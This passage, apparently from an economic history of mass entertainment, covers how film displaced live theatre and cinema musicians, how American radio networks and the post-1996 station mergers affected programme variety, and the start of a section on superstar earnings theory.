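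Small cinemas called nickelodeons, which charged five or ten cents, spread quickly across the United States between 1905 and 1907. In 1909 a Boston committee surveyed the city's theatres and found that cinemas already had 52 per cent of the weekly seats. If every theatre had sold out, cinemas would have taken only 15 per cent of the money, because a cinema ticket cost ten cents and an opera ticket two dollars.

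### Counting spectator-hours

Bakker compares plays with films by counting spectator-hours. One spectator-hour is one person watching for one hour, so a cinema that sells 300 tickets for an hour-long show sells 300 spectator-hours. His estimates for the United States follow, with prices in 1938 dollars.

| | 1900, all live | 1938, live | 1938, film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectator-hours sold | 249 million | 155 million | 6,883 million |
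| Spectator-hours per inhabitant | 3.3 | 1.2 | 53 |
| Price of a spectator-hour | $0.61 | $0.37 | $0.10 |
| Spectator-hours per hour of work | 1.2 | 2.9 | 22.4 |

Total output grew by about 9 per cent a year for nearly four decades. Extra labour and capital account for roughly a third of this growth. The rest, 5.9 per cent a year, is growth in total factor productivity, or more output from the same inputs. Bakker found no well-measured American industry that kept up such a rate for as long. An average worker had to work more than two hours to pay for one hour of entertainment in 1900, and less than ten minutes in 1938.

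The estimates for 1900 are much weaker than those for 1938. Nobody kept national records of ticket prices, so Bakker assumed that half of all tickets were for first-class shows at $1.25 and divided the rest between two cheaper kinds. The Boston survey gives some support to his estimate of 36 cents an hour in 1900 dollars, since the live shows it covered cost about 35 cents. He also rounded doubtful figures in the direction that understated growth. Even if Americans had watched twice as much in 1900 as he estimates, consumption per person would still have risen eightfold.

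Bakker doubts that cheap tickets alone explain the increase. He also counts the time spent, valued at the average hourly wage. In 1938 dollars, an hour of entertainment in 1900 required a 61-cent ticket and time worth 27 cents. By 1938 the ticket was 10 cents and the time was worth 78 cents. The total was 88 cents in both years, so he attributes the growth in demand to rising incomes. This result depends heavily on how he values time. If time is valued at half the wage, the total falls from about 74 cents to 49, and cheap tickets become important again. Ticket prices probably mattered most to people out of work in the 1930s, who had plenty of time but very little money.

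A more basic objection is that film and theatre are different things. The economists William Baumol and William Bowen argued in 1966 that the performing arts can hardly raise their productivity, because a string quartet always needs four players. Bakker replies that they left out the audience the quartet could reach through recordings. He treats film and live shows as one market, which is easier to accept for cheap vaudeville in 1910 than for opera. His earlier study, *At the origins of increased productivity growth in services* (2004), describes film as at first an entirely new product, with close-ups and outdoor scenes that no stage could offer. Film became a substitute for theatre from the 1910s onwards.

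The gain from film also depended on the live entertainment it replaced, which was already better developed in Britain than in the United States. In an overview of the industry's history, Bakker estimates that a British entertainment worker produced over 16,000 spectator-hours a year in 1900, against fewer than 2,500 for an American. By 1938 both produced around 35,000 or more. Efficiency therefore grew by about 1 per cent a year in Britain and more than 5 per cent in the United States.

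### The live entertainment that survived

Film displaced live shows in two stages. From about 1905 it replaced the companies that toured small towns, and after 1927 sound films replaced much of Broadway and the big-city stage. Americans' average yearly spending on theatre fell from $1.33 just before sound to 45 cents in 1938, while their spending on films rose from $3.59 to $5.11.

The audience for live entertainment, measured in spectator-hours, fell by 38 per cent between 1900 and 1938, but the hours people worked in it fell by almost three-quarters, so each hour of work served more than twice as many spectators. Bakker (2007), in *Structural Change and the Growth Contribution of Services*, finds that live entertainment used about twice as much capital per worker as before, roughly the same as cinema. He suggests that the growth of cities could explain all of the gain in efficiency, since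 a theatre in a larger city can fill more seats with the same show.

Cheap vaudeville theatres began showing films between acts, while large cinemas added live performances to their film programmes. In the longer run, live theatre survived mainly as expensive productions, such as Broadway musicals, or as serious work that depended on subsidies.

Bakker also concludes that the surviving live entertainment paid less than film. He gives average full-time pay in 1938 as $1,325 a year in live entertainment and $2,023 in film. But the government published no separate wage figures for live entertainment, so he used the average for all amusements outside film, which included bowling alleys, dance halls and golf courses. The film average included Hollywood salaries. Bakker thinks that pay in the theatre proper may have been well above that of cinema staff. The figures therefore do not show that actors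 and stagehands earned less than cinema staff.

### The quality race

Before about 1915, a cinema programme mixed cartoons, newsreels, comedies, travel films, sports films and dramas, none longer than about fifteen minutes. Then a single long film, with famous actors and often a famous story, became the main attraction. Bakker calls the competition that followed a quality race, although most of what he can measure is spending.

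The race to spend more on films began with a change in contracts. Producers at first sold their films outright, so cinema owners kept the extra money from a popular film. Once producers rented films out instead, better films earned them more rentals, and some large city cinemas later agreed to pay a percentage of ticket sales. The Motion Picture Patents Company, a cartel backed by Thomas Edison, held spending down between about 1908 and 1912 by limiting film lengths and rental fees. After legal action weakened the cartel, producers bid against one another for stars, directors, novels and plays.

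A film costs the same to make however many people see it. One that costs $100,000 needs ten cents from each of a million viewers but only one cent from each of ten million. A producer with a national or worldwide audience could therefore spend far more than one who served a single region, and still charge each viewer less.

Small producers could not compete with expensive films simply by charging lower rents, as Bakker shows with a hypothetical cinema of 700 seats. Each week it can sell 39,200 spectator-hours at five cents each, and it has fixed costs of $500. An expensive film fills every seat and brings in $1,960, which leaves the owner $260 after fixed costs and a rent of $1,200. A film with half the budget fills half the seats and brings in $980, so the owner would lose $120 even at half the rent. To make the same $260, the owner could pay no more than $220 for the cheaper film, less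 than a fifth of the expensive film's rent, although it cost half as much to make. Audiences never followed budgets this neatly, but the cinema's fixed costs put every cheap film at a disadvantage.

Many of the film companies that had raised money from eager investors in the 1910s went bankrupt or sold out to rivals. The survivors included Paramount, Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer and Warner Brothers. Europe was at war when film budgets began to climb, and its producers lost nearly all of their American market. Within the United States, production moved from the north-east and Florida to Southern California. The sunshine there helped, but Florida and southern France were sunny too. Studios in Southern California could also share actors, costume designers and equipment, and rent out stages that would otherwise stand idle at night. The concentration of skilled people attracted more of them.

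The film industry's measured concentration depends on whether the studios are counted as separate competitors. Bakker puts the Herfindahl index for film companies at about 0.35 in 1900 and 0.10 in 1907, so the effective number of companies rose from about three to ten as new firms entered. Between 1920 and 1940 the index was again around 0.10 or a little lower, but the market was less open than this suggests because the five largest Hollywood studios and three smaller ones had colluded, as the courts later found. Entertainment had already seen such control before film, when trusts dominated theatre and vaudeville. Bakker's tentative estimates suggest that competition from film cut the profit margins of live entertainment.

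The number of films rose even as the number of successful producers fell. The total length of film released in the United States grew from two million feet in 1910 to twenty million in 1920, while the average film grew from 700 feet to 3,000. Dividing total length by average length gives roughly 2,900 films in 1910 and 6,700 in 1920. Because films were longer, an evening at the cinema offered fewer kinds of film, even though more titles came out each year. These figures don't measure how alike the titles were, which was Adorno and Horkheimer's concern.

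### From the orchestra pit to the soundtrack

Until the late 1920s, film standardised only the picture. The music came from a pianist, organist or orchestra in the cinema, so the same film sounded different from one town to the next, just as the same sheet music did. Some cinemas, however, had replaced their players with machines. Wente and Buhler's *Better Music at Smaller Cost* discusses the mechanical instruments that firms sold to American cinemas in the 1910s.

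Playing music in cinemas was a recent occupation. According to the union journal International Musician (1931), the first exhibitors tried to manage without music, but audiences missed the atmosphere of a theatre, and cinemas then became a major employer of musicians. Allegro's *Music History* (2010), a union magazine's account of research by the historian Robin Kelley, reports that about 22,000 musicians worked in American cinemas in 1926, a fifth of the membership of the American Federation of Musicians.

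Warner Brothers introduced sound films in 1927. According to Allegro, sound equipment cost between $9,000 and $15,000, while an orchestra of fifteen could cost nearly $50,000 a year. An owner who dismissed such an orchestra would recover the equipment's price in two to four months. A cinema with a single organist saved much less. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) found that organists in the better cinemas of central Washington earned about $72 a week, or $3,800 a year, so the cheapest equipment would have taken more than two years to pay for itself. Some small cinemas in the city could not afford the change to sound and closed.

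Cinema audiences grew as the orchestras left. According to Allegro, weekly attendance rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930. *The Birth of the Talkies* quotes a Fox executive's report in July 1929 that cinemas were doing 30 per cent more business than the year before. Allegro infers that filmgoers did not miss the live music. However, sound films introduced recorded music and spoken dialogue together, and the crowds may have come for the dialogue. The attendance figures do not show whether people would have preferred talking films with a live orchestra.

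### Counting the lost jobs

Estimates of the job losses differ partly because they come from different dates. In November 1928 the trade paper Variety (1928) reported that the Loew's chain had dismissed about 125 musicians in and around New York, and that at least 100 had lost their jobs elsewhere. The union's president, Joseph Weber, later told TIME that sound films had put about 10,000 out of work. In August 1931 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that sound had displaced more than half of all cinema musicians, which would be over 11,000 if there were 22,000 to begin with.

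The Bureau's detailed survey of Washington is the best evidence of how sound film affected cinema musicians. The Bureau chose the city because the Depression had affected it less than others of its size, which made the effect of sound easier to isolate. The number of permanent musicians in Washington's cinemas fell from 193 to 72 after the change to sound, a loss of 63 per cent. In the cinemas for Black audiences, 21 of 23 musicians (91 per cent) lost their jobs.

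Three grand Washington cinemas, which still put on vaudeville acts, employed 61 of the 72 remaining musicians. In the city's other cinemas, permanent musicians fell from 115 to 11. A smaller town without a grand cinema may well have lost nearly all of its cinema musicians.

But losing a job in a cinema did not always mean being out of work, and this is another reason why the estimates differ. The Bureau followed up 101 of the displaced musicians from the white cinemas:

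| Situation in 1931 | Musicians |
|---|---|
| Full-time work in music | 11 |
| Part-time work in music | 19 |
| Work outside music | 21 |
| Left Washington | 20 |
| No job | 22 |
| Unknown | 8 |

Some of the 20 who left the city had found jobs elsewhere. Of the 22 without work, nine had no other means of support. Radio offered some new work. One local station paid musicians $3,895 in all of 1929 and $35,331 in the first eight months of 1931, though some of this money went to players who already had other jobs. Cinema projectionists benefited from sound film, and 34 assistants who had earned about $15 a week became full operators earning at least $40.

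British unemployment figures illustrate how hard it was to separate the effect of talking films from other causes. Hansard (1931) records the minister of labour telling Parliament that 4,478 musicians were registered as unemployed in June 1931, but she had no information on how far talking films were responsible.

### The campaign against "canned music"

The American musicians' union first tried strikes. In 1927 musicians in St Louis won seven weeks' full pay at cinemas that already showed sound films, although they did not play. Strikes in Chicago, Seattle and other cities the next year failed to stop the dismissals. The union then collected 2 per cent of its members' pay for a Theatre Defense Fund, which had reached $1.5 million by the end of 1928, and set out to persuade the public.

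In 1930 the American Federation of Musicians founded the Music Defense League, which spent more than $500,000 on newspaper advertisements in the United States and Canada. Smithsonian magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots* reproduces several of them. The advertisements showed a villainous robot plucking a harp beside a howling dog, feeding instruments into a meat grinder and trying to soothe a crying baby. Readers could sign a coupon to demand live music.

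One advertisement claimed that 300 musicians in Hollywood now supplied the music for thousands of theatres, and asked whether "such a tiny reservoir of talent" could nurture artistic progress. If the number is right, sound had reduced the number of musicians playing for films from some 22,000 to a few hundred. The effect on people in a small town was less clear. They might have heard the same pianist every week for years, and they could now hear full orchestras. As in the example of the ten towns, music could become more varied within each town even as the differences between towns disappeared.

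The campaign failed to win over the public. At a meeting of nearly 5,000 people in 1936, the New York branch called for a boycott of neighbourhood cinemas without musicians. Its members picketed cinemas and asked managers for live music, but achieved nothing concrete. The national union refused to support direct action against the studios, and the branch gave up in July 1937.

### What a small town gained and lost

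Film mainly widened access to entertainment. By the late 1930s almost every town had a cinema, and many of its customers had never been to a theatre before. A single-screen cinema that changed its film twice a week would show about a hundred titles a year, far more than the plays that touring companies could have brought to a small town. For every spectator-hour that live entertainment lost between 1900 and 1938, film added about 73. Without film, live entertainment might have grown with incomes, so the true loss was probably larger, but it could hardly have exceeded what film added.

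Local performers lost work, and entertainment differed less from town to town. Cinemas dropped their accompanists and also the singers and dancers who had performed before the film. Film producers had some influence on this choice. *Exhibition*, a history of how cinemas adopted sound, notes that by 1929 producers strongly disliked these live prologues, partly because cinemas could have spent the performers' pay on film rental.

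The theatre historian Jack Poggi, whom Bakker quotes, argued that managers would never have turned their theatres into cinemas if the public had really preferred live drama. But he also observed that the poorest spectators, who sat in the gallery, were the first to leave for the cinema. A play costs nearly as much to put on for half an audience as for a full one, so when the gallery emptied, the show could close even though people in the better seats still wanted it. Large cities had enough of these people to keep some theatres open at high prices, but small towns had too few, so theatregoers there lost their theatre when poorer spectators switched to the cheaper cinema.

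## American radio: local stations, national networks and the mergers after 1996

Chicago's factory workers in the 1920s bought phonographs, went to the cinema and listened to the radio. The historian Lizabeth Cohen, in *Making a New Deal* (1990), found that they mostly did so among people of their own nationality. Record companies made records in Polish, Italian and many other languages, so immigrant families could listen to songs from the old country. Hollywood films reached every district, but workers usually watched them in small neighbourhood cinemas with people from the same streets. Local radio stations set aside hours for particular nationalities, and the Chicago Federation of Labor ran its own station, WCFL.

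Advertisers, however, already described a country that was becoming uniform. In July 1926 J. Walter Thompson, the leading American advertising agency, devoted an issue of its staff newsletter to the "New National Market". The agency wrote that films, magazines, cars, standard brands and now radio were turning Americans into "a nation which lives to pattern everywhere". It sold national campaigns, so it had an interest in believing this. Chicago's workers still used local shops and banks, although national chains had already opened in the city.

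These local arrangements weakened in the 1930s. The Depression ruined many of the neighbourhood banks, shops and societies that had sustained them, while chain stores, cinema chains and radio networks grew. Cohen argues that workers also gained something from this change. Hearing the same programmes and using the same shops gave them more in common, which she considers one reason people of different origins could join the same unions late in the decade.

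Radio was not the only cause. Congress had sharply restricted immigration in 1924, so fewer newcomers arrived with the old languages, and the children of earlier immigrants grew up speaking English. Cohen's evidence comes from Chicago, which had far more immigrants than most American cities, but it does establish that records, films and radio could serve separate cultures for most of a decade. As Adorno and Horkheimer had also maintained, the technology alone did not make its users alike.

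From the start, some people had wanted radio to end such divisions. In American RadioWorks' *An American revolution on the radio dial*, the historian Derek Vaillant describes "musical progressives", social reformers who hoped that good music would bring Chicago's immigrant groups together. Companies such as General Electric and the Radio Corporation of America had a commercial reason to broadcast the same kind of music, because they sold radio sets and listeners with expensive tastes bought expensive ones.

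### The networks in 1938

A radio network, or chain, is a group of stations that broadcast the same programme at the same moment. In the 1930s programmes travelled from the studio to each station over leased telephone lines. The National Broadcasting Company (NBC) started in 1926 and ran two networks, the Red and the Blue. The Columbia Broadcasting System (CBS) followed in 1927 and the Mutual Broadcasting System in 1934. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American stations, began to investigate them in 1938. The FCC's *Report on Chain Broadcasting* (1941) gives these figures for the end of that year:

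| Type of station | Commercial stations | On NBC or CBS | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-channel (5,000 watts or more) | 52 | 50 | 96% |
| Regional | 305 | 163 | 53% |
| Local (250 watts or less) | 303 | 54 | 18% |
| All | 660 | 267 | 40% |

Counting stations understates the networks' reach, because the independent stations were mostly weak. Stations on NBC or CBS had over 85 per cent of the country's night-time broadcasting power. The two companies' networks and the 23 stations they owned or operated took more than half of American radio's revenue from selling airtime. The 310 stations outside any national network together made a small loss. Mutual had signed up 107 stations but made only 2 per cent of the industry's sales. If the three companies' shares of network sales are taken as their shares of the audience, the effective number of network companies was about 2.1.

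Listeners still heard different programmes despite this concentration among companies. Orson Welles's dramatisation of *The War of the Worlds*, which CBS broadcast in October 1938, is probably the most famous programme in American radio history. According to *Radio's America*, only about six million people heard it, less than 5 per cent of a population of roughly 130 million. Far more people chose a comedy programme on NBC that evening.

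Most stations on a network were affiliates, which had their own owners and carried the network's programmes under contract. The contracts strongly favoured the networks. NBC and CBS bound a station for five years but could leave after one, and both tried to stop it from carrying any other national network's programmes. CBS could claim any hour of a station's day at 28 days' notice. NBC could claim eight and a half hours on most stations' weekdays, including the best evening hours. A local sponsor therefore never knew how long its programme would keep its slot, although NBC's head of sales testified that a new advertiser needed at least 13 weeks to see results. If an NBC affiliate replaced a network advertiser's programme with a better-paid local one, it had to hand the extra money to NBC.

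Affiliates could refuse a programme that was against the public interest, but they had little information to judge by. The networks told them a programme's length, sponsor and general type, such as drama or dance music, and sometimes the names of the performers. An advertising agency had often produced the programme, so neither the station nor the network had decided what was in it.

National programmes still did not fill the day. The networks offered material for 16 or 17 hours a day, but the FCC found that in 1938 sponsored network programmes took up only 58 per cent of the hours that NBC could claim on its main Red stations, or about five hours a day. On the main Blue stations the figure was 19 per cent, or less than two hours. CBS used 39 per cent of the whole day on its main stations, or more than six hours. NBC's smaller affiliates carried much less than its main ones. These figures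 are a minimum for all network programming, because affiliates could also take the networks' unsponsored concerts, talks and educational programmes. Even so, stations had room for a good deal of local broadcasting, though seldom at the most valuable times.

The contracts affected listeners most directly when they kept a popular programme off the air. In 1939 Mutual bought the exclusive right to broadcast baseball's World Series, with the razor company Gillette as sponsor, and offered the games to stations on the other networks. Some stations wanted them, but NBC and CBS reminded these stations of their contracts, and thousands of people could not hear the games. Mutual had no outlet in 45 cities of more than 50,000 people. Fewer than 50 of the 92 cities with more than 100,000 people had even three full-time stations, so a few exclusive contracts were enough to shut a new network out.

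The FCC was willing to keep the networks because it accepted that a national audience could pay for entertainment that no single town could afford, much as Bakker found for film. It also wanted listeners to hear community concerts, civic meetings and local sport. In the example of the ten towns, it wanted each town to keep its own songs and add the network's. It banned exclusive contracts, limited the networks' claims on stations' time and barred any company from running two networks. The Supreme Court upheld the rules in 1943, and NBC sold the Blue network, which became the American Broadcasting Company (ABC).

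### Why two stations might both play country music

The FCC expected rivalry among networks and stations to produce "a well-diversified, high quality program service". In *Program Patterns and Preferences, and the Workability of Competition in Radio Broadcasting* (1952), the economist Peter Steiner argued that stations competing for advertisers may instead prefer to imitate one another. This is called programme duplication. Rival channels offer the same kind of programme because a share of a large audience can be larger than the whole of a small one.

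Anderson and Coate (1999), in *Market Provision of Broadcasting*, illustrate the idea with a town where three quarters of listeners want country music and one quarter want talk. Suppose the town has two stations with different owners, and one already plays country. If the other chooses talk, it gets 25 per cent of listeners. If it also plays country, it gets half of the country audience, or 37.5 per cent of all listeners. Both stations therefore play country, and neither serves the people who want talk.

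A single owner of both stations would run one as a country station and the other as a talk station. Two country stations would together attract 75 per cent of listeners, the same share as one would alone. Switching one to talk would add the other 25 per cent, who would have no programme if the two stations competed.

Adding stations can also solve the problem. If three rivals all play country, each has 25 per cent, so none would gain or lose by switching to talk. If there are four, each has only 18.75 per cent, and the first to switch to talk rises to 25 per cent.

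| Stations | Programmes | Audience of each | Listeners served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rivals | Two country | 37.5% | 75% |
| Two with one owner | One country, one talk | 75% and 25% | 100% |
| Four rivals | Three country, one talk | 25% | 100% |

Four rival stations thus offer the same two kinds of programme as one owner with two stations. Steiner considered the extra country stations a waste.

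In Steiner's model, concentrated ownership increases variety, because an owner gains nothing by taking listeners away from its own stations. This contradicts the usual argument about ownership. Adorno, for example, had expected popular songs to become uniform once a few large companies controlled them. NBC once owned both the Red and Blue networks, so by Steiner's logic the FCC's decision to separate them could have made American radio less varied. The evidence on NBC is mixed. The Blue network carried the NBC Symphony Orchestra and a programme for farmers, while the Red had most of the advertising. But the Red also carried the Metropolitan Opera, so NBC had not simply divided the networks by taste.

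### Second choices

In *Program Competition, Diversity, and Multichannel Bundling in the New Video Industry*, Wildman and Owen set out several assumptions on which Steiner's result depends. Every programme belongs to a distinct type. Listeners treat programmes of the same type as perfect substitutes and split equally among them. A station's income depends on the size of its audience, and people who cannot get their favourite type turn the radio off.

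The last assumption matters most. In *Institutional Structure and Program Choices in Television Markets*, the economist Jack Beebe (1977) allowed people to accept a second choice and produced counterexamples to Steiner's result. Suppose that everyone in the town would listen to light variety if their favourite were not available. A single owner no longer needs both country and talk, because one light variety station would attract the entire town, even though it is nobody's first choice. The owner can then save the cost of running a second station.

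Two rivals in the same town would still both play country. If one switched to light variety, it would attract only the 25 per cent who prefer talk and lose a third of its audience. Competition gives 75 per cent of the town their first choice and the rest nothing, while a monopoly gives everyone their second choice. Which is better depends on how strongly listeners feel about their choices, and a model that only ranks preferences cannot measure that. Advertisers who pay by the listener don't measure it either, because they pay the same for a devoted listener as for an inattentive one.

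Rivals may also settle on the second choice when tastes are more divided. Ten groups of equal size might each have a different favourite but all accept light variety. Two rivals that both broadcast variety would get 50 per cent of the audience each, and either would drop to 10 per cent if it switched to one group's favourite. Nine rivals would also all offer variety, since a ninth of the audience is more than a tenth. With eleven, each would have only about 9 per cent, so one would switch to a group's favourite and get 10. That would leave less for the stations still offering variety, and they would switch one by one until every group had its own station. A small increase in the number of stations can therefore turn complete uniformity into great diversity.

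Real audiences are never so neat, but broadcasters recognised the pattern. *Policy Discourse and Broadcast Practice*, an article on American network regulation, describes it as the well-known phenomenon of "least objectionable program" viewing. Networks aim for programmes that many people share as a second choice, because their first choices differ. The result is close to the homogenised culture Macdonald feared. In Beebe's model it comes from having few channels funded by advertising, and it can happen even when people's tastes remain as different as ever.

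*A Theory of Broadcast Media Concentration and Commercial Advertising* (Cunningham and Alexander, 2002) reports Beebe's finding that whether competition or monopoly gives more variety depends on the distribution of tastes and the number of channels. Wildman and Owen add that with enough channels, competitors will eventually supply every type of programme whose audience can cover its cost. They also doubt that two programmes of the same type are ever perfect substitutes. If one country station plays old ballads, a second that plays this month's hits still adds some variety.

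Steiner and Beebe also took the number of advertisements and the price per listener as given. Anderson and Coate object that the price depends on how many advertisements a station sells, and that the station chooses that number knowing that too many will drive listeners away. A theory that leaves this out cannot reliably predict which programmes will be profitable. In Cunningham and Alexander's model, a more concentrated industry might fill more of each hour with advertising, which would leave less time for programmes of any kind.

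### The mergers after 1996

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 provided an unusually good test of these theories. Before the Act, a company could own at most three or four stations in a local market, and at most 20 AM and 20 FM stations nationally. The Act removed the national limit and raised the local one to between five and eight, depending on the number of stations in the market. Companies immediately began to buy each other, and the FCC approved the transfer of almost 4,000 stations in 1996.

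In *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?* (2001), the economists Berry and Waldfogel compared 243 American radio markets in 1993 and 1997. The average Herfindahl index of station ownership rose from 0.127 to 0.210, which is equivalent to a market going from about eight equal-sized owners to fewer than five.

They begin with a simple model to show that, in theory, mergers could either increase or reduce variety. Listeners' tastes lie along a line from 0 to 1, and people listen less the further a station is from their own taste. Two independent stations both settle in the middle. If one company owns them, it moves them to ¼ and ¾, where each suits its listeners better, and its profit per station rises by more than 80 per cent. But if listeners are choosier and stations are cheaper to run, there may be room for three independent stations, at 1/5, 1/2 and 4/5. A company that bought all three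 would close the middle one, reducing variety. It might also move the other two a little closer together to leave no room for a new competitor.

Berry and Waldfogel measured variety by counting formats, the labels that the industry uses for types of station, such as "country", "top 40" and "classical". Simply comparing 1993 with 1997 would mix the effects of mergers with everything else that changed in those years. They therefore used the fact that the Act allowed companies to buy more stations in large markets than in small ones. If mergers affect variety, the change should be greater in large markets. The averages were as follows:

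| Stations in the market in 1993 | Owners | Stations | Formats | Formats per station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 10.3 → 10.0 | 11.3 → 15.3 | 7.6 → 10.4 | 0.69 → 0.69 |
| 15 to 29 | 18.8 → 15.2 | 21.2 → 24.7 | 11.6 → 15.0 | 0.55 → 0.62 |
| 30 or more | 29.7 → 20.7 | 35.9 → 37.0 | 16.2 → 20.4 | 0.46 → 0.56 |
| All 243 markets | 18.6 → 14.9 | 21.3 → 24.5 | 11.5 → 14.8 | 0.57 → 0.63 |

The largest markets lost nine owners on average and gained hardly any stations, but formats per station rose steeply. In the smallest markets, neither ownership nor formats per station changed much. This fits Steiner's argument that an owner of several stations avoids duplication among them. The result held when Berry and Waldfogel measured concentration in other ways and when they used 1989 figures to account for trends that began before the Act.

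The evidence on the total number of formats is weaker. In Berry and Waldfogel's main estimate, mergers added about 0.15 of a format for each owner a market lost. The average market lost 3.7 owners, so mergers would account for little more than half a format of the 3.4 it gained. The smallest markets gained 2.7 formats with almost no change in ownership, which also suggests that most of the growth had other causes. When Berry and Waldfogel allowed for earlier trends, the effect disappeared, and in one version of the calculation it reversed. The safest reading is that mergers led to fewer new stations without reducing the number of formats.

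Companies that owned several stations in a market could have made their formats more varied than they did. Two stations in the same market with the same owner were slightly less likely than an unrelated pair to have exactly the same format, but more likely to have similar formats, with some of the same songs among their 30 most played. Of the pairs with a common owner, 28 per cent had similar formats, against 18 per cent of unrelated pairs. Trade journalists called one company's cluster of New York stations for female listeners the "Wall of Women". A company might group its stations like this because its staff know one kind of music well. Berry and Waldfogel think it also kept competitors out, because companies grouped their stations' formats more closely in large markets, where a new station could survive with a smaller gap between existing formats.

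### Counting songs instead of formats

Stations can change their format labels more easily than their music. In 1993 only 0.18 per cent of stations had the hybrid label "adult contemporary/contemporary hit radio". By 1997 the figure was 2 per cent, while fewer stations were labelled simply "adult contemporary". Berry and Waldfogel take the new hybrids as a sign of growing variety. Some of them surely were, but more finely divided labels could produce the same increase even if stations kept playing the same songs.

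Formats also differ in how much variety they add. In one week of 1998, 14 of the 30 songs that rock stations played most were also in the top 30 for alternative stations, so the two formats together offered 46 different songs. Country and jazz shared none and offered 60, yet both pairs count as two formats. The result can also depend on how formats are classified. The FCC used a different list and found that the number of formats had grown less in large markets after the Act, the opposite of what Berry and Waldfogel found.

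In *The Effects of Mergers on Product Positioning* (2010), the economist Andrew Sweeting examined what stations actually played. He used electronic logs from 1,094 music stations for the first week of each month between April 1998 and December 2001. The average station played 1,367 songs by 177 artists in five days. Sweeting compared pairs of stations with the same format in the same city, such as two rock stations in Chicago, and looked for changes when one company came to own both.

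Sweeting used two measures of how different a pair of stations was. The simpler one is the proportion of a station's songs by artists the other station does not play. The other takes account of how often each artist appears. If a station plays three artists 10, 0 and 5 times, its position is (2/3, 0, 1/3). Sweeting measures the angle between two stations' positions on a scale from 0 for identical playlists to 1 for playlists with no artist in common. A second station at (1/3, 0, 2/3) plays the same artists, so the simpler measure is zero, but it plays them in different proportions, so the angle is about 37 degrees out of 90, or 0.41 on Sweeting's scale.

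When two stations came under common ownership, their playlists became less alike, as Steiner would have predicted. The proportion of songs by artists not heard on the sister station rose by 7 percentage points. The change came in the six months after a merger, with no sign of it beforehand, so the merger was probably the cause. But the new owner set its stations apart by having at least one of them pursue a competitor's listeners. That station's playlist became more like the competitor's, by about 6 percentage points on the same measure, though this estimate is less certain.

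An invented example with three rock stations and seven artists shows how this can leave variety unchanged. One company buys stations A and B, and a rival owns station C.

| | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Station A plays artists | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Station B plays artists | 1, 2, 4 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Station C plays artists | 5, 6, 7 | 5, 6, 7 |
| Different artists on the three stations | 7 | 7 |

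Stations A and B went from sharing two artists to sharing none, while B and C went from sharing none to sharing two. All three stations had the same format throughout, so counting formats would not reveal either change.

Sweeting found much the same in the logs. Mergers had no significant effect on the total number of artists that a city's stations in one format played, as long as a competitor remained. When one company came to own every station in the format, the number rose by 7 per cent. Steiner's argument therefore works best in the extreme case he described, where the owner has no competitor to take listeners from. In the example of country and talk, one company owns both of the town's stations, so there is no third station for either to move towards.

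Audiences shifted along with the playlists. The merged pair gained about as many listeners as other stations in the format lost, so the format's total audience did not change. Some competitors then switched formats. Sweeting also found that the merged stations had not attracted listeners by cutting advertising, since they broadcast about 12 minutes of commercials an hour both before and after the merger.

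Both economic studies can be right, because they measured different things at different times. Berry and Waldfogel counted kinds of station across whole markets up to 1997, and Sweeting counted artists within single formats from 1998. A market could gain a jazz station while its rock stations kept playing the same artists. Sweeting's playlist evidence is more detailed but covers less of the industry. It comes from successful music stations, mostly in larger cities, and from only 46 changes in whether two stations had the same owner. The logs also leave out speech, and neither they nor a list of formats would show whether a merged company had replaced a local presenter or closed a newsroom.

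### The same format in another city

Counts of the formats in each market measure variety within a place, which can rise while places become more alike, as in the example of the ten towns. Sweeting's comparisons give some idea of how similar stations in different cities were by about 2000.

To find out how far competitors avoid each other, he compared two kinds of pair. Some were the only two stations of their format in one city, with different owners. The others were in different cities of the same region, and each was the only station of its format in its city. On average, top-40 and rock stations differed more from a competitor in their own city than from a station of the same format in another city. The average distance on the angle scale was 0.70 within a city and 0.53 between cities for top-40, and 0.78 and 0.58 for rock. Country stations were more alike in both comparisons, at 0.31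 and 0.27.

These distances cover only a few years, and there are no comparable figures from the 1950s, so they cannot show that American cities' radio stations had grown more alike. They also do not suggest that national chains were the main cause of any similarity. Sweeting notes that the successful stations in his sample still chose their music locally, even when a large national company owned them. His earlier work found that national ownership made playlists in different cities only slightly more alike. Independent programmers in separate cities could arrive at similar playlists without instruction from a head office, because they were choosing from the same national supply of records for audiences with similar tastes.

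## American television: star performers and the three-network audience

Elizabeth Billington, an English soprano, reportedly earned about £10,000 in one London season around 1801. That was nearly forty years' income for the retired naval captain whom St Clair took as a typical gentleman. Better communications later allowed business leaders to run far larger enterprises than their predecessors, and so to make larger fortunes. The economist Alfred Marshall did not expect any singer's earnings to rise as far above Billington's, because a human voice could reach only a limited number of people.

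Records and broadcasting removed that limit. In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the American economist Sherwin Rosen asked readers to imagine what Billington would have earned with radio and the phonograph. His theory explains how small differences in talent can produce enormous differences in pay under two conditions. First, audiences will not accept quantity in place of quality. Someone who wants a wall built can hire two slow bricklayers instead of one fast one, so the fast one earns at most about twice as much. But two mediocre comedians are a poor substitute for one good one, as the economist Felix Koenig remarked in the American Economic Association's *Testing the "superstar hypothesis"* (2023). Second, a performer can serve a larger audience at little extra cost. When technology makes this possible, the best performers take customers from everyone else and gain a larger share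 of the audience and of income, a result known as the superstar effect.

Economists disagree about how much stardom depends on talent. Rosen assumed that stars are better than their rivals, if only slightly. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, restates his 1985 theory that people enjoy performers more when they know more about them and can discuss them with friends, so they benefit from following whoever is already popular. One of several equally gifted singers can then become a star largely by luck. Both theories predict concentration, but only Rosen's implies that the stars are the most talented performers.

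### Stage size times talent

Rosen's main prediction went without a direct test for decades, partly because nobody can measure talent on a numerical scale. Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, avoided the problem by studying how the incomes of entertainers changed when television arrived. In his version of the model, each theatre hires one act:

revenue = price × (stage size × talent)^power

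Stage size represents how large an audience the theatre can serve. The power depends on how steeply costs rise with audience size, so it increases when large audiences become cheaper to serve. If two acts have equal stages and one is twice as talented, the better act brings in twice as much revenue at a power of 1 and four times as much at a power of 2.

In practice, stages differ in size. A good act adds more revenue in a large theatre than in a small one, so the largest theatre outbids the others for the best act. If the better act also has a stage twice as large, its revenue is four times its rival's at a power of 1 and sixteen times at a power of 2. The table shows how a town that always spends $1,000 on entertainment would divide the money between the two acts.

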